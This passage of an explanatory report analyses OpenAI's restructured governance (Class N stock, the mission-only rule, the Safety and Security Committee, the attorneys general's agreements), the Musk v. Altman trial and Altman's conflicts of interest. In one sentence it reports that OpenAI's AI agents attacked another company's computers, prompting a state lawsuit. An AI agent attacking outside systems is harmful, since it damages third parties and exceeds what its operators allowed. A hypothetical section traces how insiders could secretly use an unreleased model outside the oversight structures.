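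The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. The difference may be deliberate, and it is accurate, because Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors. Stockholders need a two-thirds vote to do so and can remove no more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer incorrectly reported that the nonprofit had the sole power to both appoint and remove directors.

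In October 2025, stockholders other than the nonprofit held 74% of the shares. If each share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed removing a director, the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have had to support the removal. Microsoft could have defeated it by siding with the nonprofit. The company had seven directors, so the stockholders could have removed two in a year, and the nonprofit would have chosen the replacements.

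Investors therefore cannot take over the board in this way, but they can threaten individual directors with removal. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they would target anyone who seemed too attached to the mission. A chief executive who was popular with investors might get them to remove his two firmest critics. Investors could also act against him by removing two of his allies, though a nonprofit friendly to him would appoint others.

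How well Class N stock restrains insiders depends on who controls the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board still elects its own members, and the agreements barely regulate who serves on it. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's bid, and that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. If most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the chief executive, Class N stock would mainly protect him from investors.

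The nonprofit can also give up its control. Under the memorandum, it keeps its powers only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to relinquish that stock. The directors would need a reason consistent with the mission. They would probably also have to notify California first, since giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, but they would not need the state's permission.

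### Decisions that need the nonprofit's approval

While the nonprofit holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a merger or sale of the company;
- issue more Class N stock;
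- create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with some exceptions for an existing class called Class B; or
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

These approvals protect the nonprofit against an open attempt to take control. Without the nonprofit's consent, an insider could not have the company issue him a new class of shares that elected directors, sell itself to a business he owned, or remove the mission from its certificate of incorporation. Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company. If the listing required new shares that could vote on directors, the nonprofit would have to approve them.

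An insider who wanted to use the technology would rarely need the nonprofit's approval. The company can train a model, decide who may run it, set an executive's pay or sign a contract with an army without it. Renting a model to an insider's own business would require approval only if it amounted to selling a material asset. The company might also be able to weaken its conflict-of-interest policies on its own. The nonprofit has an approval right over governance guidelines, where companies often put such rules, but the memorandum lists "conflict of interest policies" separately.

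### The mission-only rule

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance the same three interests as the directors of any other Delaware PBC. On "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This rule, in Article III of the company's certificate, is narrower than the old company's operating agreement, which had put the mission above all else, according to Not for Private Gain.

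If a model would earn $10 billion but might help people make biological weapons, an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the revenue against the danger. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to, though they can still consider money as a means of serving the mission. According to Fortune, Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in a blog post that the nonprofit's stake grows in value as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will use it to fund its philanthropy. A director could sincerely argue that $10 billion would pay for medical research, or that delay would give a less careful lab the lead. A judge would find it hard to tell either argument from ordinary commercial reasoning.

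The words "or any other interest" may matter more for preventing capture than the ban on considering profits. A director might let a colleague misuse a dangerous model out of friendship, or because they supported the same politician. OpenAI Group's certificate would forbid the director from considering either interest, while Delaware's PBC statute leaves it unclear whether such motives create a conflict of interest if no money changes hands.

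That helps only if the misuse is a safety or security issue, and neither agreement defines the phrase. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is plainly a security issue. Using a model to write propaganda for an executive's preferred candidate might not be one, and Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. The rule also applies only to directors and members of the nonprofit's safety committee, so it does not bind engineers or most executives.

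### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board and had four part-time members when the restructuring closed. It oversees how all of OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model falls below the risk thresholds OpenAI has set for itself.

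OpenAI also promised the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit and the company were to include this right in a contract and promptly send California a copy. The scope of the right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 15, 2024, board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

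The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, held the post when the restructuring closed. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives all the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are sent about safety and security.

Another clause entitles the nonprofit to OpenAI Group's research, models and employees, free of charge, if it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end this arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The SSC could use the clause to borrow engineers and inspect records. But an insider who had gained control of the nonprofit could also use it to request access to the company's best models, and his own board would settle any dispute.

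Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. It also warns that the warrant could bias the committee toward early releases, because the nonprofit gets nothing from it unless the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. The lack of staff seems the more serious problem, because it forces committee members to rely on the company to tell them what needs their attention. The warrant pays the nonprofit, not the members themselves.

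### Two boards with almost the same members

When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said it had done this "to avoid fragmented governance". Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

When the nonprofit considers removing a director of the company, the two nonprofit directors who don't sit on the company's board cannot outvote the six who do. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". The agreements require the shared directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the company helps teach the directors how to oversee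 it.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees, which keeps Altman off the committee that sets executive pay. The agreements set no similar standard for the nonprofit's board. They call for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but don't specify what those policies must forbid.

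In October 2025, the company also adopted a rule that appears in neither agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. It used to require only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, described the change in an analysis for the trial.

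The new rule initially made little difference, because the company had six directors besides Altman, and four votes are both a majority and two-thirds of six. With eight nonemployee directors, however, removing the chief executive would take six votes instead of five, so three directors could keep him in his job. The nonprofit could use its Class N stock to replace one or more of the three, but that would be far more public than an ordinary vote, and directors who remembered November 2023 might hesitate to do it.

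### Reports, meetings and notice

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law lets a PBC keep its statement private. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general or his staff twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings.

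The nonprofit must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that materially weakens its Class N rights. The notice must include all material facts, and the 21 days do not begin until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

The notice period does not give California a veto. If the nonprofit filed a complete notice on March 1, the state would have until about March 22 to persuade OpenAI to stop or persuade a judge to intervene. That is enough time for a prepared office to seek a temporary order. But an insider who used a model privately would not trigger the notice requirement, because he would not be asking for the nonprofit's consent.

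### Who can enforce the promises

Some of these promises are in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and others are in private contracts. The rest appear only in the agreements with the attorneys general, as far as public documents show.

| Promise | Where it is | Who can enforce it | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of directors and the six approvals | Certificate and agreements | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | Amendment with the nonprofit's written approval; 21 days' notice if it weakens Class N rights |
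| Mission-only rule | Certificate and agreements | The nonprofit, other stockholders and, through the nonprofit, the attorneys general | Amendment with the nonprofit's written approval |
| SSC's approval right | Contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group | The nonprofit, under the attorneys general's supervision | Agreement between the two, with a prompt copy of material changes to California |
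| SSC's power to halt a release | Nonprofit's board resolution and agreements | The nonprofit and the attorneys general | New resolution after advance notice to the attorneys general, who could object that it breaks the agreement |
| Nonprofit's free access to models and staff | Contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group | The nonprofit | Termination only with the nonprofit's written consent |
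| OpenAI Charter, two nonprofit-only directors, independent majority, reports and meetings | Agreements | The attorneys general | In California, written consent of the attorney general and the nonprofit |

The certificate is the hardest to change, because an amendment normally needs the approval of the company's board and a majority of its shares. The nonprofit and Microsoft together held about 53% in October 2025, enough for that majority if each share carried one vote. Nobody had amended the certificate by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

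The nonprofit can enforce most of the promises, but its directors would often be suing a company they also run. Other stockholders could sue directors who broke the mission-only rule. OpenAI might answer that these stockholders need a 2% stake, worth about $10 billion in October 2025, because Delaware requires one for suits over a PBC's balancing duty. The stockholders could reply that the threshold does not apply because the mission-only rule forbids balancing. No court has decided the point.

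California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalties and gives members of the public no rights. It ends only if the attorney general and the nonprofit both agree in writing. Their agreement does not require a judge's approval or a public announcement, so a future attorney general could quietly release OpenAI from every promise in the memorandum.

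Not For Private Gain thinks the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. They can point to a broken promise instead of proving a breach of fiduciary duty, and the regular meetings give them a reason to keep asking questions. But California Attorney General Bonta did not rely on the memorandum when he sued in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company's computers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allowed him to sue OpenAI Group directly and seek penalties.

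The OpenAI Charter is the weakest of the promises that bear on capture. A lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions", and the Delaware Department of Justice expects the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. Those principles include avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so the agreements address an insider who wants power, but only by reference to the Charter. The Charter is not in the company's certificate, however. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment would have to be there to bind the company legally, and the same is presumably true of the pledge about power.

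### Verdicts on the deal

In the California Department of Justice's announcement, Bonta claimed to have ensured that charitable assets would serve their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritize safety. Jennings was pleased that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Her statement fairly describes the directors' duties on those subjects, but it overstates what the agreements can guarantee, because the company initially decides which questions count as safety or security.

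Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It still considered the restructuring contrary to the mission and a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit had managed the business. That loss may be smaller than it looks, since the old board's most important decision did not last. The group acknowledges that the mission-only rule and the regular meetings are useful only if the people involved take them seriously.

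Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, was much harsher. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board had tried in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, although the result tends to support Weissman's pessimism. Kolter later testified that the SSC had formally asked for two models to be delayed. "Illusory" therefore goes too far as a description of the nonprofit's legal powers. But it is a reasonable prediction of what would happen if the nonprofit had to oppose the chief executive, because most of the directors who would decide also sit on his company's board.

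### A model that OpenAI does not release

Suppose OpenAI trains a model far better than any rival's at research, hacking and persuasion, and its executives decide to keep it for internal use. They might have a good reason, such as fear that criminals would misuse it. If they explained this to the company's board, Kolter would receive the same information. The directors would have to consider only the mission, and the SSC could impose conditions. The SSC's best-known power, to halt releases, would be of little use because no release would be planned. But its authority also covers model development, and "mitigation measures" is broad enough to include limits on who may run a model.

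Now suppose that the chief executive tells only a few engineers about the model and uses it to help his own investments and his political friends. None of the six approvals applies, because the company has not sold anything or changed its certificate. Kolter is entitled to what the company's board receives, but the board has received nothing about the model. The nonprofit could demand access to the model or borrow an engineer to examine the logs, but it would first need to know there was something to look for. The executives who brief the attorney general every quarter could leave the model out, and the company could also omit it from the annual report, which it writes itself.

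No clause in the California Attorney General's memorandum expressly requires anyone to tell the SSC about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The best argument for such a duty relies on the SSC's approval right. If running a dangerous model is an action "relating to safety and security", the company breaks its contract by running one without asking the SSC. The contract may even state a duty to report. But an executive could decide that his use of the model raised no safety issue without the committee ever having the chance to disagree.

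OpenAI's own policies fill some of this gap. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests and safeguards dangerous models, covers models it uses internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's AI safety law. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the newer framework, but that framework mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally.

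## Musk v. OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

The attorneys general settled with OpenAI out of court, but Elon Musk, a founder who had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued. At a three-week trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's leaders explained what they had done with the charity. Musk lost because he had waited too long to sue, and the court did not rule on whether Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

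### Who can sue besides the attorney general

A private plaintiff in a charity case must first show that he has standing to enforce the charity's purpose. In California, a charity's directors and officers have standing, as do people with a contractual or property interest in its assets.

*Turner v. Victoria* protects a director who loses her seat after suing. It would probably not have helped Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who gave up their seats in November 2023 without suing. It also did not help Musk, who filed his case more than six years after leaving the board. Shivon Zilis, another former director, joined the suit as a plaintiff in November 2024, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025).

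Musk sued as a donor. Donors normally have to leave enforcement to the state (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*), but he relied on an exception for gifts that create their own trust. Suppose a donor gives a university $10 million "for education". The university can spend the money on almost anything it does, and the donor has no say. If he instead gives it on the agreed condition that the university run a free clinic, the university has taken on a specific obligation, and he has a much better argument that he may enforce it.

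Donors could be a useful check on insiders, because insiders don't appoint them and can't remove them. But a charity that stops relying on gifts also stops gaining new donors with this right. Since 2019, OpenAI has raised most of its money from investors, and investors who buy shares in the business are not giving anything to the nonprofit.

### The gift as a trust

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). OpenAI used the same figure at the trial, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web puts his gifts at about $44 million, but the difference does not change the legal argument.

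To prove a breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that his gift had created a trust and that the defendants had violated it. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the first question depended on what Altman and Brockman had told Musk when they were setting up OpenAI. A donor doesn't have to use the word "trust", but he must have meant to impose an obligation, not merely to express a hope.

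Musk's evidence began with text messages from 2015, in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk claimed that his terms for funding OpenAI were that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

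The messages support the second term better than the first, but neither very strongly. In his reply, Musk raised a concern about governance but did not say what OpenAI had to do. Altman described a nonprofit in his message, but the law generally lets a nonprofit own a business. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation promised open-source technology only "when applicable". Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, argued that the money came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

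Even if there was a trust, it was unclear what property remained in it. OpenAI said that it had spent the $38 million years earlier, as intended. A court can still protect a clinic built with a donor's money, but not money already spent on nurses' wages. OpenAI's spending on research falls between the two, because it paid for work that produced technology, which the nonprofit later transferred to its for-profit partnership. Musk needed the court to treat that technology, and the business built on it, as his gift in a new form.

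He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means that a defendant has received a benefit it would be unfair to keep. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, explains that Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching the trust, but sought restitution for unjust enrichment from OpenAI Group as well. In a third claim, Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

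### The rulings before the trial

Musk first sued in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June without giving a reason. He filed the case that went to trial, *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722, in federal court on August 5, 2024, and expanded it on November 14. He then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the court decided the case.

At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "stretch" to say that Musk would suffer irreparable harm, and she asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". The judge said that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

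The judge refused the injunction on March 4, 2025, and offered Musk an early trial on whether a binding agreement existed. Some of his antitrust claims survived for a later phase, so Fortune (2025) went too far in describing his case as reduced from four lines of argument to one.

The refusal meant that even Musk, one of the richest plaintiffs in the world, had no court order to stop OpenAI from restructuring before trial. The early trial planned for the fall of 2025 did not begin until April 2026, six months after the restructuring was complete. By then Musk was asking the court to undo a finished transaction, and Microsoft and thousands of employees held shares in the restructured company.

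Eleven days before the restructuring closed, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing to enforce a charitable trust and that no such trust existed. It also challenged his fraud claims, which were no longer part of the case when the trial opened.

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to let OpenAI and Microsoft avoid a trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear, but Musk claimed that his gifts "had a specific charitable purpose" and described terms consistent with OpenAI's stated purposes. She let him try to prove at trial that he had attached those terms, without ruling that he had.

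She then split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase. The jury in the liability phase was only advisory because a judge normally decides claims of this kind, and she would make the final decision herself, as Fortune (2026) explained before the trial.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That is roughly 3,500 times what Musk gave. Before the trial, the defendants asked the judge to exclude four of Wazzan's opinions (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Wazzan had been testifying for an hour in the remedies phase when the verdict interrupted him.

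Musk gave up any claim to the money for himself, so the charity would have received all of it. This made his case look more like one brought by an attorney general. But the charity was also a defendant, and its board still included Altman, its chief executive. A payment of $150 billion would not have made it more independent of him.

Musk's request to remove Altman and Brockman addressed that problem more directly. He asked the court to take Altman off the nonprofit's board and to remove both men as officers of the for-profit company (WYSU, 2026). A court order would have bypassed the board that had reinstated Altman in 2023. Staff could not have reversed the order by threatening to leave, though they could still have followed Altman to another company.

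Musk also wanted to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, which Michigan Public describes as dismantling the for-profit entity and The Next Web describes as reversing the October 2025 restructuring. Reversing the restructuring, the narrower remedy, would have restored the profit caps but endangered what the attorneys general had just obtained, including the mission-only rule in OpenAI Group's certificate. Two weeks before the trial, OpenAI accused Musk of a "legal ambush" over his proposed remedies.

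### The evidence

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and the lawyers gave their opening statements the next day. Musk testified first, for three days, and told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity" (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

Musk's strongest evidence was a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In one entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. In another, from November 2017, he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly say they were committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Gonzalez Rogers had cited the November entry when she sent the case to trial.

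Musk's lawyers argued from both the journal and what happened next. They said that within months of Musk's departure, Altman and Brockman created the for-profit and began a series of deals with Microsoft worth $13 billion. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The jury also heard about Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

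Molo's comparison fits the transfer of staff and technology out of the nonprofit. It fits less well with what the nonprofit received in return, since a museum that sold its paintings would not normally go on appointing the buyer's directors. By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly reminded the jury of this. Fair payment would be a good defense to a charge of theft under the rules in *Oberly v. Kirby*, but it would not settle whether the founders had broken a promise to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

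The journal is also limited evidence of wrongdoing. The "morally bankrupt" entry concerns unfairness to Musk, and a charity's directors do not owe a donor a place in its business. The November entry is more damaging because it concerns what the founders were telling other people about the charity. But it records Brockman's thoughts on a plan under discussion, more than a year before OpenAI created the partnership.

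OpenAI's best evidence was Musk's conduct in the 2017 quarrel. His co-founders testified that he stopped funding OpenAI once they refused him control of a for-profit. Altman told the jury that the founders had not thought AGI "could be under the control of any one person", though Musk's lawyers could reply that the same objection applied to Altman's control.

OpenAI's lawyers considered the lack of supporting witnesses the weakest point in Musk's case. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told The American Lawyer (2026) that no one else had backed Musk's testimony that Altman and Brockman made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. Savitt was an advocate describing a trial he had just won, but The Next Web also reports that Zilis, Musk's fellow plaintiff and the mother of four of his children, did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments.

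Jurors heard very little about AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over whether AI had damaged humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also called the case "a gigantic irony", because Musk was complaining about the dangers of a for-profit AI company while building one.

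Her restriction was sensible in a dispute about gifts and promises, and it indicates the limits of a case like Musk's. Brockman's $30 billion was clearly relevant to unjust enrichment. If Brockman had instead used an unreleased model to help a politician, Musk's lawyers would have struggled to identify a benefit that the court should make him give back.

### The time limit

The verdict form had eight questions and began with the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that this issue could cut the jury's work short, and it did. On May 18 the nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. and reached a unanimous verdict before 10:30.

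Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Each period ran from when he learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cutoffs by month.

| Claim | Defendants | Cutoff | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | August 2021 | Too late |
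| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and OpenAI Group | August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | November 2021 | Not reached |

Musk filed his case on August 5, 2024. The first two cutoffs are three and two years before that date, August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022. The third is November 14, 2021, three years before he amended his complaint. His trust claim was too late if he knew enough to sue by July 2021, but in time if he first had reason to suspect a breach in September 2021.

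Musk said that he had realized what was happening only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. That would have put him inside every limit, although by only a few months for unjust enrichment. He also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, which his side said had removed the caps on profits. (OpenAI did not formally replace the capped interests until October 2025, but the 2023 deal gave Microsoft a larger stake that grew by 20% a year.)

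In response, OpenAI pointed to its public announcements of the for-profit partnership in March 2019 and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment that July, both more than two years before the cutoff for the trust claim. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017. He had taken part in the founders' talks about a for-profit, so he had more reason than most donors to understand the partnership announcement.

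Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the parties disputed when Musk learned of the alleged breach. After the jury decided that question, she accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The claim against Microsoft failed without the jury considering it. Daily Journal reports that the jurors found for Microsoft on the statute of limitations, but under the verdict form they were to skip every remaining question once they had found that the first two claims were filed too late. Microsoft could be liable only for helping with a breach of trust, and Local News Matters explains that the claim failed because Musk no longer had a claim for the breach itself.

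A breach that is too old to sue over may still have happened, and Microsoft made its largest investment in 2023, well after the cutoff for that claim. If the investment was itself part of the breach, Musk could have argued that he sued over Microsoft's role within two years. But he needed the jury to separate the 2023 deal from the events of 2019, and the jury had already rejected his timeline when it answered the first question against him.

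### What the court left undecided

No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman, Brockman or the nonprofit breached one, whether Microsoft helped them do so, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. The jury also did not decide two other defenses, laches and unclean hands. Laches defeats a claim when the plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. The unclean hands defense was based partly on Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business.

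Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". Savitt told reporters that it was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one, because the jury had found that Musk saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The jury made no such finding. It did make a factual finding about timing, which required it to disbelieve Musk's account of when he should have known, so "technicality" understates the result. But the finding does not clear Altman and Brockman of the underlying charge or show that the 2019 transfer was proper.

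The Next Web also describes it as an open question whether donors to a nonprofit AI lab can challenge its conversion at all. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk, one such donor, go to trial, and future plaintiffs can cite that decision. They would still have to persuade another judge, and most would have weaker evidence than Musk's text exchange with the chief executive.

### The written order and the appeal

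Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict in a written order on May 20, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language commentary. The order did not end the lawsuit, because the antitrust and competition claims remained for a second phase. A party can usually appeal only after a court has resolved the whole case.

To avoid the wait, Musk asked the judge on May 19 to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if there is "no just reason for delay". He argued that the charity claims were independent enough of the antitrust claims to go ahead alone. As of August 10, 2026, according to Mondaq's account, the judge had not entered such a judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. It is unclear whether either had happened by December.

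(An appeal that Musk's company xAI did take to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns a different case. In it, xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.)

If Musk appeals, he will be challenging a finding of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict. The advisory jury complicates an appeal because its verdict technically has "no standing" with the higher court, according to Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals court would therefore look to the judge's own findings. Musk would have a better chance with a question of law, such as whether the 2023 investment could count as a new breach with its own deadline.

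The case could also end in a private settlement. On July 1 the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, with authority over every claim that had not reached a final judgment, which seems to include the charity claims. The talks are confidential, and the mediator has to tell the court only whether they took place and whether they succeeded. Musk and OpenAI could therefore agree to end the appeal in exchange for concessions on their business disputes, but they could not release OpenAI from its charitable obligations without involving the attorney general.

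### Does the result let insiders loot charities?

Musk said he would appeal because the decision was "creating a precedent to loot charities". It created no such legal precedent, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one concerned what a single donor should have known by certain dates. The attorneys general have their own right to sue, and California's has ten years to do so. They do not need to prove that Musk's gift created a trust, because OpenAI's certificate dedicates all of the nonprofit's assets to charity.

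A better version of Musk's complaint is that OpenAI changed by public steps over several years, each of which looked modest next to the one that followed. A donor who sued in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in control, that investors' returns were capped and that nobody had lost anything. A donor who waited to see whether this stayed true might learn, as Musk did, that the deadline to sue had passed. An insider who moved a charity's assets openly and slowly could benefit from the same problem, but one who acted in secret would not, because the deadline does not start to run until the donor has reason to suspect him.

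The attorneys general can fill this gap only if they choose to. Bonta declined to join Musk's suit, although the court's March 2025 order lists him among the parties. He could still sue over the 2019 transfer, but his own agreement has replaced the structure he would be challenging. A sitting director could also sue, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

The lawsuit did give the attorneys general evidence their own negotiations had not made public. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal and took sworn testimony from Altman and the directors who had dismissed him. A donor of ordinary means could not have paid for this, and Musk had a commercial reason to because he owned a competitor. His motives may have hurt him with the jury, but the journal and testimony are no less useful to a state official who wants to investigate.

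## Insiders' own companies and the law of self-dealing, 2021 to 2026

Musk sued too late, but the trial made details of Sam Altman's private investments public. On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops treatments for aging.

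Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, and his reported salary is about $76,000 a year. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he told a conference in November 2026 that he should have taken Brockman's advice and accepted equity. His wealth comes largely from outside investments, including companies that sell to OpenAI, so he can have a conflict of interest without owning equity. Equity would not have removed that conflict. If he had owned 3% of OpenAI and a third of Helion, a $100 million overpayment to Helion would have cost him about $3 million through his OpenAI stake and brought him about $33 million through his Helion stake.

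As the Kirby case showed, a conflict of interest is not in itself a breach of duty. The jury never decided whether Altman had enriched himself improperly, so the deals below are conflicts of interest that have not been proven to be breaches.

### Helion, Reddit and Cerebras

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into the company in 2021. He owns about a third of it. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. In 2024 the companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power in the future, but OpenAI has never bought any. Altman testified that he had recused himself at both companies and left the signing to others.

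When Molo asked what the recusal had meant in practice, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire's report from the courtroom audio. By his own account, he recused himself from the decision but not from proposing the deal. He also acknowledged that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while he chaired Helion's board. If he decides which suppliers the other directors consider, they may never hear about a better deal, even though they can still reject a bad one without him.

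Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, when Helion and OpenAI began to discuss a larger deal. He kept his shares and said he would "still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. Leaving the board ended his duty of loyalty to Helion as a director, but his financial interest had always been the more serious conflict.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* reports, citing a single unnamed source, that the proposed deal would give OpenAI 5 gigawatts of power by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Outlook Business puts OpenAI's share at 12.5% of Helion's output. These figures imply that Helion would be generating 40 gigawatts by 2030, although its first plant is still under construction and nobody has shown that fusion can produce power commercially.

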